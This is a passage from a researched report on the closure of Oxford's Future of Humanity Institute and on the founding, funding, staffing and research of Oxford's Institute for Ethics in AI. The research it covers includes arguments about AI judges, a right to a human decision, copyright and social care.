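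The faculty had long known about FHI's ties to effective altruism. Ord was already working at FHI when he helped to found the movement. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had a "weird beef" with it and suspected a personal grudge. That does not explain why the Global Priorities Institute stayed open after FHI closed, since it belonged to the same faculty and employed William MacAskill, another of the movement's founders.

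Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom similarly complained of a "pressure to conform", Cherwell reported.

The timing fits Bowerman's explanation. After Open Philanthropy's money eased the pressure to write for other academics, FHI moved further from the faculty's standards just as it began to ask for more of the faculty's time. Ough spoke to an academic from another department whose impression was that the philosophers did not have much regard for FHI.

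But Bowerman's contrast is too sharp. The faculty had used FHI's work with insurers and governments as evidence of Oxford philosophy's influence, so it cared about more than journals. And a faculty that thinks little of an institute's research can ignore it, particularly if someone else is paying. Low regard better explains why the faculty would not put up with much inconvenience for FHI than why FHI was closed.

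FHI caused considerable inconvenience, and the two sides partly agree on this. According to Bostrom, the university gave its own lack of capacity as the reason for the closure. Sandberg, who blames the faculty for much else, also mentions its limited capacity for hiring. The load grew quickly after 2018, and the freeze followed about two years later.

FHI's size made the problem harder to overlook. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, but gives no figures. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef where odd fish can live unnoticed in the crevices. In his comparison, FHI was a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and could either stay exposed or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours.

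FHI had millions of pounds to spend, so the shortage of administrative capacity still needs explaining. A few more administrators would have cost a small part of the 2018 grant, even if university pay scales made good ones hard to attract. Nobody has said whether FHI offered to pay for extra staff in the faculty's office, or whether the faculty would have accepted.

Limited capacity also explains what happened in 2020 better than what happened in 2023, when FHI was much smaller. FHI may still have been a burden in 2023 because it had lost the administrators who used to do most of its paperwork, or the faculty may have run out of patience. Oxford did have room for something similar. Ough notes that within four months of the closure, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, which promised big-picture thinking about the future of AI.

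Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty on FHI's behalf for four years in the early 2010s, puts more of the blame on Bostrom. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he suggested that ordinary incompetence in managing the relationship was probably the biggest cause of the closure. Ough also quotes him as saying that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

By Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, when he arrived in 2011, people at FHI regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the man once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted, though sometimes only through a procedure it had been ignoring. The administrator was soon working overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines.

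This is good evidence that the rules were not the main obstacle when FHI was small, but weaker evidence about the years just before the freeze, when Ó hÉigeartaigh no longer worked there. He accepts that ill feeling on both sides may have made the problem impossible to fix by then. He also criticises FHI for praising administrators who worked absurd hours instead of dealing with the cause. Flynn, whose time at FHI was more recent, agrees that nobody should work like that but blames Oxford for making it necessary.

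Bostrom was not well placed to improve matters himself. He worked at night and spent half the year with his wife and son, who lived in Montreal. Singh, at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. Being left alone gave him time to think, and he tried to protect his researchers from interruption too. But by all accounts he spent little time on relations with the faculty. Cremer, the former FHI researcher who criticised the field in *Democratising Risk*, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was useful in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute with political problems.

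Sandberg concedes much of this under the heading "Where we failed". He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. He recommends finding friendly "translators and bridgebuilders" within the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh had done that job when FHI was a small group with a few grants, but it was much harder once FHI had 40 people and £13.3 million to spend.

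## How was the Institute for Ethics in AI founded and run?

On 19 June 2019, when FHI was close to its largest size, Oxford announced a gift of £150 million from Stephen Schwarzman, co-founder and chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone. The gift was mainly for a building, which the University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* describes as a centre for seven humanities faculties, including philosophy, with a library, a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat auditorium. The building would also house a new Institute for Ethics in AI.

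At least one early news report, Kirka's *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies* (2019), presented the whole sum as money for the institute. John Tasioulas, the institute's first director, described the gift more accurately in *Interview with John Tasioulas*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He said its purpose was to bring nearly all of Oxford's humanities departments under one roof, along with a cultural programme and the institute.

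Schwarzman added £25 million in March 2022, when the city council approved the plans. The University of Oxford said the money would help it put up an environmentally sustainable building. He gave another £10 million in February 2023, bringing his total to £185 million.

None of these announcements gives the institute's share or mentions an endowment for it (a fund whose investment income pays for posts indefinitely), so it is hard to compare the institute's wealth with FHI's. A hypothetical share of one tenth of the original gift would have been £15 million, more than FHI's largest grant. If nearly all the money went on construction, the institute would have had to find much of its income elsewhere.

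The evidence is mixed on whether the institute had secure long-term funding. Tasioulas said that its members did not depend on "soft money", meaning grants that run out, and that it had five posts for associate professors or professors. Somebody must have promised long-term funding for those posts. But the 2019 announcement also included a promise to campaign for more donations for the building and its programmes. In an advertisement apparently for the first director, the University of Oxford asked for a record of winning research income and a willingness to help with fundraising.

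Other donors have since paid for parts of the institute's work. According to Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024), the Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, funds the Human-Centered AI Lab. The University of Oxford's job advertisement *Director of Research* describes a five-year fellowship programme named after Schwarzman. The name suggests that he paid for the programme, but the advertisement doesn't confirm this.

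### Philosophy as a deliberate choice

Oxford probably put FHI in the Philosophy Faculty because Bostrom already worked there, but it gave an intellectual reason for putting the Institute for Ethics in AI there. The 2019 announcement compared AI with medicine, where the humanities had helped guide the debate on ethics thirty years earlier. A base in philosophy would let Oxford bring the same kind of expertise to automation and the use of algorithms.

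Tasioulas developed this argument when he took the job, telling Pickles (2020), in *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI*, that too much of what people called AI ethics was slogans or the language of corporate governance. In his view, medical ethics had been at its best when its leading figures were also serious moral philosophers. He also thought Oxford suited the project because its philosophy department was the largest in the English-speaking world and its undergraduates always studied philosophy alongside another subject, such as physics or computer science.

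However, he wanted philosophers to work closely with computer scientists. In the APA interview, he said this would keep the institute's work tied to what AI could really do, and he warned against speculation that escaped "the orbit of the feasible". He did not mention FHI, though some of its critics would have accused it of such speculation.

These arguments come from people who were promoting the institute, and they don't mention any other department that Oxford considered as a host. The gift narrowed the choice, because Schwarzman was paying for a humanities building and philosophy had the strongest claim to ethics among the faculties moving into it.

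The computer scientist and AI researcher Nigel Shadbolt, principal of Jesus College, did the most to set up the institute. He launched it publicly, and in December 2019 the university described him as responsible for overseeing its development (University of Oxford, 2019). Under his guidance, the institute looked for partners in industry and at other universities before it had a director. It also had a steering group, according to an early University of Oxford web page. One member, Michael Parker, advised Britain's health service on the ethics of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

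The Institute for Ethics in AI now calls Shadbolt its "founding architect", and Tasioulas credited him with a key role. Neither says whether basing the institute in philosophy was Shadbolt's idea, but he has since praised the choice. He remains on the institute's senior management team.

### The dispute over the donor

In September 2019 a group of students, staff, councillors and local people published an open letter against the gift. They wrote that the centre would be "built with the proceeds of the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". The letter had 42 signatories when the student newspaper Cherwell first reported it in *Billionaire’s Oxford donation sparks protest*, and over 100 by that November, according to Cherwell's *‘Oxford Against Schwarzman’ anticipates billionaire’s arrival with new call to action* (2019).

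The signatories and the campaign that grew out of the letter objected to Blackstone's conduct as a landlord, its investments in oil and gas, and Schwarzman's support for Donald Trump. Leilani Farha, then the United Nations' expert on the right to housing, had accused the firm of contributing to the housing crisis. Critics also linked Blackstone to the destruction of the Amazon rainforest through Hidrovias, a Brazilian shipping company whose port lay at the end of a controversial highway.

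Blackstone called the allegations false, saying that Hidrovias had no interest in the highway and that Blackstone had created over 64,000 rental homes since 2012. But the port itself was open to criticism. *Too Close for Comfort* (Jacob, 2019) cites an evaluation for the World Bank Group, which found that river transport caused fewer emissions than the alternatives, but that developing the port was likely to speed up the conversion of natural habitat to farmland.

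Ben Jacob, who wrote that article for the student magazine Isis, belonged to one of the groups that had signed the letter. His account is also the most detailed on how Oxford handled the gift. He reports that the university negotiated with Schwarzman for three years, and that the talks came to be covered by a non-disclosure agreement. Oxford announced the result during exams, three days before the end of the academic year, and held its first open meetings in July, when most students were away. A university committee that reviews donations had approved the gift, but Oxford refused to publish the committee's findings, arguing that this would put off future donors.

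The campaigners wanted an elected body of staff, students, alumni and local representatives to review donations, and a guarantee against job losses. One of the signatory groups wanted Oxford to return the money. The university replied that:

- its checks had covered ethical, legal, financial and reputational questions;
- its policies did not allow donors to influence academic freedom or the content of research;
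- it had to keep the gift confidential until its Council had approved it;
- it had been discussing a humanities building for more than a decade but had no money to build one.

Louise Richardson, then vice-chancellor, asked whether people really thought Oxford should turn down the biggest gift in modern times. Oxford accepted the gift and later accepted two more from the same donor.

Some outside commentators focused less on Schwarzman himself than on large donations to universities. An article on Zawya, a business news site, argued that his generosity widened the gap between British universities. The Standard's *New Oxford academic centre symbolises UKs big donor era* later linked such gifts to cuts in government funding, which had led universities to seek more money from the very rich.

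The reported objections were about where the money came from and how Oxford had accepted it, not about whether philosophers would study the right questions about AI. These accounts contain no example of Schwarzman choosing a researcher or a topic. But the university has not published the terms of the agreement, so outsiders have to take its word that he has no influence.

### Permanent posts and temporary ones

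Oxford chose Tasioulas, a philosopher of law who had taught there from 1998 to 2010, as the first director. He arrived from King's College London in October 2020. The University of Oxford's *Inaugural director and academic team appointed to Institute for Ethics in AI* introduced "a team of seven philosophers", two of whom were doctoral students. The others, besides Tasioulas, were:

- Carissa Véliz, an associate professor and tutorial fellow of Hertford College;
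- Milo Phillips-Brown, an associate professor and tutorial fellow of Jesus College;
- Carina Prunkl, a postdoctoral researcher who came from FHI;
- Ted Lechterman, a postdoctoral researcher from the Hertie School in Berlin.

The two associate professors were also tutorial fellows, who teach a college's undergraduates in small groups, so they had Oxford's usual kind of permanent post, shared with a college. Tasioulas thought this was important because other Oxford philosophers would then accept the institute's members as "genuine peers". He contrasted this with the "parallel play" of small children, who sit side by side without playing together. According to Bowerman, FHI and the faculty had much the same problem.

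Such a post can also outlast its holder. Phillips-Brown is no longer on the institute's list of staff, and the University of Oxford advertised an associate professorship with Jesus College, starting in September 2025, for a specialist in theoretical philosophy who would also belong to the institute. Raphaël Millière now has a post that matches this description, so the college and the faculty seem to have replaced Phillips-Brown.

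The institute's junior researchers are on terms much closer to FHI's. The University of Oxford's *Early Career Research Fellow in Philosophy/Ethics in AI* offered three years at £38,674 to £46,913 a year, with a research allowance of £2,000 and a connection to Balliol College. The University of Oxford's *Early Career Research Fellow in Ethics in AI and Law* offered the same pay for three years, with a connection to Oriel College. Although the second job was in law, the Faculty of Philosophy was the employing department. Tasioulas's remark about soft money therefore describes the senior posts better than the junior ones, which expire however they are funded.

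The institute recruited during FHI's hiring freeze. In April 2021, a few months into the freeze, the University of Oxford (2021) advertised a post in political philosophy and invited applicants to contact Tasioulas, Chris Timpson, who chaired the Philosophy Faculty Board, or the dean of the Blavatnik School of Government. By March 2022 the institute had eight academics and four doctoral students.

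The faculty could evidently still make appointments in those years, which suggests that it was willing to make room for AI research when the posts fitted its usual pattern. The explanation that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI could still be true, because a handful of standard posts involves far less work than FHI did.

### Advice and administration

The institute launched publicly in February 2021 with a panel on AI and democracy, according to the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI*. It later appointed an Advisory Council of eight people from technology, philosophy, ethics and policy, which it said would "advise, guide and inform" it. The faculty and the Humanities Division retain formal authority over staff and money, under the regulations that also applied to FHI.

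The Institute for Ethics in AI differs more from FHI in its everyday administration. In August 2026, its *Institute team* listed nine professional staff for 16 managers and researchers. The institute manager, Emily Morris, is responsible for finance, operations and compliance. Others handle recruitment, events and communications, and some of them also serve the lab and the fellowship programme. At least four of the nine work mainly on events or publicity, so fewer than nine deal with contracts and accounts.

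Even so, several of the institute's staff handle the kind of paperwork that FHI's staff and the faculty office used to argue about. In September 2025, the institute advertised for a new manager to support what the University of Oxford called "a period of rapid growth and change". The advertisement also made financial stability part of the job, another sign that Schwarzman's money may not cover everything.

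### From Tasioulas to Harcourt

Tasioulas's directorship ended in 2025, about five years after it began. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director* announced an interim successor for 12 months but did not mention Tasioulas or his reasons for leaving. He is not on the August 2026 staff list.

Edward Harcourt, a professor of philosophy at Oxford and a fellow of Keble College, works on ethics and the philosophy of mind. From 2018 to 2022 he was a director at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body, where he helped develop a programme on responsible AI. On his appointment, the institute said he would strengthen its relationships with the Philosophy Faculty, Computer Science and the rest of the university, as well as with government and business. Former FHI staff have said that FHI neglected its relations with the university.

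It is unclear whether Harcourt's appointment is still temporary. In April 2026, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt* still gave his title as "Director (Interim)". By late August, the institute's staff list no longer described him as interim, and the University of Oxford's *Professor Edward Harcourt* also called him the director. Neither page announces a permanent appointment or a search for another director. If his original 12-month term began in 2025, it would end in 2026, so the university may have extended it or confirmed him as director without much publicity.

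The 2026 version of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *About the Institute* still describes it as part of the Philosophy Faculty, and there is no sign that Oxford plans to move it out. The institute and the faculty share the Schwarzman Centre, which also houses the Oxford Internet Institute. The centre opened to academics on 13 October 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* (2025). Before that, the institute's fellows worked at the faculty's address in the Radcliffe Humanities building.

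### The two institutes' terms

The table compares the institute's terms with FHI's. It draws mainly on Sandberg and Ough for FHI and on Oxford's own announcements and advertisements for the institute.

| | Future of Humanity Institute | Institute for Ethics in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Oxford Martin School, research grants and private donors, then mainly Open Philanthropy | Schwarzman's gift, with later support from other donors; share of the gift and any endowment not published |
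| Type of post | Mostly fixed-term, usually two or three years | Senior academics in established posts, several with colleges; junior researchers usually on three-year contracts |
| Disciplines of staff | Philosophy, mathematics, computer science, neuroscience, biosecurity, political science and others | Mostly philosophy, with law, social science and computer science |
| Teaching duties | No general duty documented | College and faculty teaching for associate professors with tutorial fellowships; duties of junior fellows not documented |
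| Building | Littlegate House, then Trajan House with effective altruist charities | The faculty's building, then the Schwarzman Centre with the faculty |
| Relation to the faculty | Part of it, but few staff with permanent faculty posts | Part of it, with senior philosophers who are also regular members of the faculty |

Philosophers make up a smaller share of the institute than they did in 2020. Going by the profiles on its August 2026 staff list, nine of the 16 managers and researchers are philosophers, three are lawyers and two are social scientists. The other two are Shadbolt and the director of research, Caroline Green, who works on human rights in health and social care. Of the eight graduate scholars, three are studying philosophy, three computer science, one law and one population health.

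At least twice, the institute has made the kind of senior appointment from another discipline that Sandberg found nearly impossible at FHI, by sharing the post with another department. Ekaterina Hertog, a sociologist, holds her post jointly with the Oxford Internet Institute, and Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law, holds his jointly with the Faculty of Law. In each case, the other department was able to judge the candidate's work and was interested in having the candidate as a colleague.

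This approach doesn't always succeed. Tasioulas said in the APA interview that the institute had filled three of its five senior posts. Véliz, Phillips-Brown and Hertog filled those three, so the 2021 search for a political philosopher, which involved the Blavatnik School, had apparently not led to an appointment.

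## What does the Institute for Ethics in AI study?

Most of the Institute for Ethics in AI's recent publications are about AI that people already use, and legal scholars wrote roughly half of them. Its *Publications* page lists 28 items for 2025 and 2026. The table leaves out four blog posts and a casebook, and sorts the other 23 by the labels used for FHI. The count is new and is based mostly on titles.

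| Kind of question | Publications | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual or formal | 8 (35%) | How trust in AI relates to transparency; what counts as a "high-risk" AI system |
| Policy design | 7 (30%) | How to regulate websites that trick their users; an international bill of rights for AI |
| Normative | 6 (26%) | Whether to halt AI to protect meaningful work; longtermism and catastrophic risk |
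| Empirical | 2 (9%) | Digital technology in unpaid care; what AI can and cannot do |

Legal scholars wrote all seven of the policy design items. Two publications on social care by Caroline Green, the director of research, count as normative because they are about what makes a use of AI responsible, though they could also count as policy design. Only one of the 23 items, a paper on longtermism by the philosopher Emma Curran, is clearly about the far future. The list is not directly comparable with FHI's technical reports, because it consists mainly of books and articles, while FHI used its reports for work that journals were unlikely to accept.

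### Humanistic ethics

While he was director, John Tasioulas set out humanistic ethics, the approach he wanted AI ethics to take. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he argues against preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences overall. His main example of the theory is *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on the dangers of advanced AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Tasioulas suspects that many leading people in AI take the theory for granted because their work has trained them to look for something to maximise. Governments come close to the theory when they judge a technology by its effect on national income.

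If only the total satisfaction of preferences matters, enough bloodthirsty spectators in a Roman arena could justify feeding Christians to the lions, and the victims would have no right against it. Many preferences are racist or sexist, or rest on false information. People who live under oppression may also learn to want very little, so satisfying their preferences could leave the oppression in place. Tasioulas concludes that ethics has to ask what people should prefer, and that we cannot learn this from data on what they do prefer.

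He considers these objections fatal. He admits that some philosophers have revised the theory to meet them, but doesn't argue against the revised versions in this short essay. Russell's practical proposal, that machines should be uncertain about what people want so that they ask and accept correction, may also survive the criticism. Someone who rejects preference utilitarianism could still welcome such machines.

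Tasioulas starts from the view that there are many values. A good life can include achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and morality includes justice, charity and the common good. He thinks no common scale ranks every combination of these values. For example, teaching might suit someone better than surgery even if no single profession is best for her.

Tasioulas applies this to bail. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat a bail decision mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend, and they call unwanted variation between judges "noise". Tasioulas points out that a judge may also consider how serious the charge is and who depends on the accused. Two judges could reasonably weigh these things differently, so some of what looks like noise may be acceptable.

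People also care about how someone reaches a decision. A patient wants the most accurate cancer diagnosis and has little reason to mind whether it comes from a doctor or a program. But Tasioulas argues that a defendant may reasonably object to a robot judge even if its sentences are less biased than a human's.

His third theme is participation. Tasioulas thinks well-being consists largely in doing worthwhile things. If it were just a pleasant state, a government could provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He thinks work is one of the main places where adults do worthwhile things, so a guaranteed income would replace the wages of people who lost their jobs to AI, but not the activity. He makes a similar point about democracy. Public debate may lead to better decisions, but taking part in it also affirms that citizens are free and equal, which is a reason not to hand political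 questions to experts or machines.

This approach gives engineers less help than preference utilitarianism does. A program that allocates hospital beds needs some rule for weighing urgency against fairness, and a list of values doesn't supply one. Tasioulas's emphasis on participation suggests that the public should choose the rule, but it leaves open which rule they should choose.

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) later looked to ancient philosophy for more guidance. They deny that people must start ethics again from nothing because of AI, and claim that Aristotle's basic approach is the most compelling framework for dealing with AI.

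### Should a machine replace a judge?

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, examines the example of the robot judge in detail. He tests AI against the requirement it should be best able to meet, that officials decide cases by the rules they have announced. He sets aside mercy and democratic control because he regards them as values distinct from the rule of law.

The argument for AI judges is about results. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that it doesn't matter how a program reaches its judgments if they persuade expert lawyers at least as well as a human judge's do. Sunstein adds that a program gives the same answer in identical cases, which human judges often fail to do. In one American study of randomly assigned asylum applications, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

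Tasioulas doubts that AI tools are as reliable as their supporters assume, but his main objection would apply even if they were. He argues that the rule of law is valuable chiefly because it respects people's ability to weigh reasons and decide how to act. A judge shows this respect partly by explaining the decision, and a program's explanation can fail in four ways:

- The developer may keep the program secret, or may not know why it decided as it did.
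- The explanation may be too technical for the people in the case to understand.
- The explanation may not justify the decision. One program that told wolves from huskies had learned to look for snow in the picture, and another predicts American patent cases from details such as the names of the judges and law firms.
- The program may give sound legal reasons that played no part in its decision.

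Tasioulas first gave this argument in a 2021 lecture. Language models can now write legal reasons that an ordinary person can follow, which weakens the objection about technical explanations. It is harder to establish whether those reasons produced the decision, so that objection still has force.

A judge can also commit herself to the law and take responsibility for a particular decision. The people who design and install a program are responsible for it in general, but none of them made that decision. Tasioulas thinks litigants have reason to value a judge who answers to them personally, even when they lose. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose the algorithm herself but reports that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even knowing that a human might make more errors.

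Finally, Tasioulas values what he calls reciprocity. Citizens use the law to guide their conduct, and a judge uses the same law to assess it. In a trial, each side can put its case to someone who is equally bound by the law and must show that she considered their arguments. He thinks this relationship has some value apart from the verdict, although a grossly unjust law could destroy it.

Defenders of AI judges can reply that Tasioulas is comparing programs with ideal judges. Real judges may decide first and write their reasons later, and they are often hard to hold to account. Tasioulas answers that a human judge could at least live up to the ideal, so litigants have something to hope for. That hope does little for an asylum seeker whose case goes to the judge who admits 5%. His conclusion allows for this, since he accepts that better results could outweigh the losses and wants people to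 consider each proposed use separately.

Stern (2024), an appeal judge in New South Wales, finds a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now, in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*. But courts have far more cases than they can handle, and Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025) describes human rights courts turning to automated tools to reduce their backlogs.

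### The right to a human decision

Tasioulas's argument gives people a reason to want a human judge. A right to one would go further, because it would impose a duty on governments even when a program is quicker and cheaper. Tasioulas has proposed such a right in other work. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile from a philanthropy that supports his research, gives the "right to a human decision" as an example of the new human rights he is developing.

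Yuval Shany, an international lawyer who once chaired the United Nations Human Rights Committee and later became a fellow of the institute, makes the legal case in *From digital rights to international human rights*, a blog post from December 2023. He traces the right to a 1978 French law banning certain decisions about people's conduct that relied only on automated profiling. The European Union developed the rule, and its 2016 data protection regulation gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Shany finds versions of the right in Chinese law, several American states and an African Union treaty.

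He then asks whether this legal protection is becoming a human right, which would have to belong to everyone, be impossible to forfeit and bind states. He thinks it is well on the way. Lawmakers already defend it with the kinds of reasons they give for other human rights, such as protecting dignity and preventing arbitrary power. He acknowledges that the case is weakest on political support, since lawmakers rarely claim that countries broadly agree on the protection. The laws also differ on whether they ban automated decisions, let people opt out or only allow an appeal.

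In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley looks for protection in the existing right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. She argues that courts should interpret this right in light of human dignity, which includes protection from dehumanising treatment. If courts agreed, defendants might not need a new right, but people claiming welfare benefits could still need one where no trial takes place.

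Suppose a program refuses a woman's claim for disability benefit. The European rule would normally let her insist that a person decide, although the regulation allows exceptions, including some under national legislation. On Tasioulas's account, she needs reasons she can dispute and an official who is accountable for the refusal. But if officials take six months and the program takes a day, requiring an official to decide every claim could leave her without money.

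A government could let the program approve claims but require an official to decide any claim it would refuse. This would keep much of the speed and give a human decision to the people with the most reason to want one. The wording of the rule would also matter, because an official who signs whatever the program recommends might satisfy a ban on decisions based "solely" on automation.

Shany has since moved from this one right to a longer list. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *White Papers*, he consulted human rights centres on four continents and proposed an initial seven rights for an international AI Bill of Human Rights. The institute's *Expert Insight panel discussion* launched his white paper on 18 February 2026. The bill is still a proposal, and its main difficulty is likely to be winning the political support that Shany found lacking in 2023.

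Ignacio Cofone, the institute's professor of law, is trying to change privacy law. Many privacy laws rely on people consenting to the use of their data. In *The Privacy Fallacy*, Cofone argues that consent gives people little protection because they cannot foresee what companies will infer from their data or do with it. He would make companies liable for the harm they cause. AI strengthens his case because programs can infer things people never disclosed. He also wrote a white paper for the Canadian government's 2026 review of its Privacy Act, so his research can reach lawmakers directly. The institute has not reported any resulting change in the law.

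### The Accelerator Fellowship Programme

Green leads much of the institute's applied work. She trained in law, human rights, investigative journalism and the study of ageing, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green*. In March 2025 the university announced the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, led by Green (University of Oxford, 2025). The first fellows included Shany and Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and studies bias in AI.

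The fellowships last six or twelve months. The Institute for Ethics in AI asks applicants for specific outputs, a link to at least one of its research priorities, and "clear pathways to impact beyond the academy", with milestones. FHI's Research Scholars Programme was much less prescriptive.

The fellows do not all share Tasioulas's views. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *All Pages*, an index of the programme's website, includes a profile of Sunstein, whose enthusiasm for algorithms Tasioulas had criticised. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined to work on digital democracy, according to a University of Oxford (2025) podcast with her. Projects in the index include a collaboration with the BBC on young people's trust in AI and a report on facial recognition by the US airport security agency.

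**Social care.** Green researches care for older and disabled adults. Her 2025 white paper defines responsible use as use that "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach fundamental values of care". These values include human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing.

A care worker might, for example, use a chatbot to write a resident's care plan. The plan could be accurate about his medicines and save the worker an hour, but omit that he wants to bathe without help. This use would not meet Green's definition because it weakens his independence, even if it never physically harmed him. The definition is less helpful when the values conflict, such as when bathing alone would put him at serious risk of a fall.

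The white paper followed a summit in Oxford in March 2025. The Institute for Ethics in AI reports that 150 people came, including care workers, technologists and people who have received care, and that the minister for social care spoke. It calls the white paper "co-produced", meaning that people affected by the technology helped to write it. This is close to the participation that Tasioulas recommends. Green and colleagues published another paper on long-term care in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2026.

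The institute's account of this work covers the meeting and the publication that followed. It includes no figures on whether care homes changed their practices or residents were better off, so there is no way yet to judge the effect on care.

**Copyright.** In December 2024 the British government began consulting on how copyright law should apply to AI. Its preferred option was to let developers train AI on creative works unless the owners opted out. On 18 February 2025, Green and Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, held a workshop on the plans. Ksiazek writes in *First AI and Creativity Workshop* that Kidron stressed that the creative industries urgently needed to respond.

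*The Oxford Consultation on Copyright and AI* (2025), from the Institute for Ethics in AI, contains a joint statement by 29 signatories. The signatories objected that the government had set artists against AI companies. They argued that a wide copyright exemption would damage the creative industries and penalise AI companies that already paid for licences, to the advantage of the largest technology firms. Green and Morrison (2025) similarly argued that workable legal and ethical rules would help both AI and human creativity.

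The argument about licences is good, because a company that pays for its data is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't have to. But the agreement is less impressive than it may seem, because at least six signatories worked for organisations representing publishers, photographers, musicians or other rights holders, and none represented a leading AI developer.

The government later dropped its preferred option. The UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* says that most respondents rejected the plan and that ministers will not change the law until they are confident the reforms will meet their aims. This is roughly what the workshop participants wanted, but nothing in the public record links the workshop to the decision, and many others had made the same objections. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford IP researchers cited in UK government report on copyright* credits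 a different group, the Oxford Intellectual Property Research Centre, with contributing evidence.

### Turning philosophy into software

Some of the institute's researchers want to build their ideas into AI systems. The largest project of this kind is the Human-Centered AI Lab, which began in 2024 under Philipp Koralus, the McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI. According to Daily Nous, the lab wants philosophers and technologists to translate philosophical concepts into open-source software. The lab's funder, the Cosmos Institute, calls this method "philosophy-to-code". Koralus hopes to train "a new class of philosopher-technologists".

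Suppose a team wanted to build an assistant that respects its user's autonomy. It would have to:

1. say what autonomy means;
2. choose behaviour that would respect it, such as giving reasons on both sides before making a recommendation;
3. write software that behaves this way;
4. test whether people who use it make decisions they still endorse a month later.

A philosopher can help with the definition and also notice when a test measures something else. For example, users might be happy with their decisions because the assistant flattered them. Koralus's *Reason and Inquiry* (2023) is a possible starting point for such work. It presents a formal theory of reasoning in which people try to settle questions and make mistakes when they settle them too soon. An assistant based on the theory might raise another question before its user reaches a conclusion.

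The lab's aims also reflect the values of its funder, the Cosmos Institute, which wants technology to promote reason, decentralisation and human autonomy. Oxford's press release named the same three concepts. Decentralisation is a contested goal in AI, and Bostrom had worried about too little central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The lab would be doing philosophy as well as applying it if its researchers were free to conclude that some uses of AI need more central control.

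No title on the institute's publication list is an evaluation of software from the lab. The lab also holds public lectures, and the institute reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the second.

The institute has also brought in doctoral students from computer science. Desiree Cho joined in 2025 as a Computational AI Ethics Scholar, and Nigel Shadbolt is one of her supervisors. The institute says Zandi Eberstadt aims to design AI that measurably improves wellbeing in different cultures. Varad Vishwarupe studies how to make AI systems explainable to their users. Eberstadt will have to define wellbeing before she can measure it, and Tasioulas would warn her against using a single score.

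In 2023, for example, Carina Prunkl and colleagues published LUCID, a method for exposing bias in a program. Testers usually feed a program examples and look at its decisions. LUCID starts from a decision, such as approving a loan, and works backwards to the kind of applicant the program would be most likely to approve. If those applicants are mostly men, the program may be biased even if its overall accuracy is good.

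### Existential risk and longtermism

The Institute for Ethics in AI mentions neither existential risk nor longtermism in describing its mission. Tasioulas has written more about existential risk than most of his colleagues, and he opposes giving it priority. In his 2022 essay he doubted that artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, would arrive in the foreseeable future, and he thought that discussing it often distracted people from existing AI. He wrote this before ChatGPT appeared, and later progress has weakened his doubt about timing more than the rest of his view.

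The University of Oxford's *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI* reports that he worries less about a distant future than about present damage to dignity and democracy, though he also fears the use of AI in war. In his interview with the Blog of the APA, he also called climate change and nuclear proliferation existential challenges and wanted democratic publics to deal with them alongside AI.

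Tasioulas also objects on philosophical grounds to the usual story of a dangerous superintelligence. Russell treats intelligence as skill in achieving a goal, whatever the goal is, so a machine that destroyed humanity to make more paper clips could count as superintelligent. Tasioulas finds this idea of intelligence impoverished. He asks why a superintelligent machine would fail to notice that some things are right or wrong, if they really are.

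This challenges Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But a machine might recognise that an act is wrong and still not care, as some people do. A machine that was merely very good at achieving its goals could be just as dangerous, whatever anyone called it. Tasioulas partly accepts this, since he calls the possibility of such machines disturbing.

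His brief criticism of effective altruism, which provided much of FHI's support, appears in a footnote to the 2022 essay. He suggests that the movement treats ethics as guidance for individuals and neglects institutions, which makes it conservative in effect. That description poorly fits FHI's governance programme, which studied states, companies and treaties.

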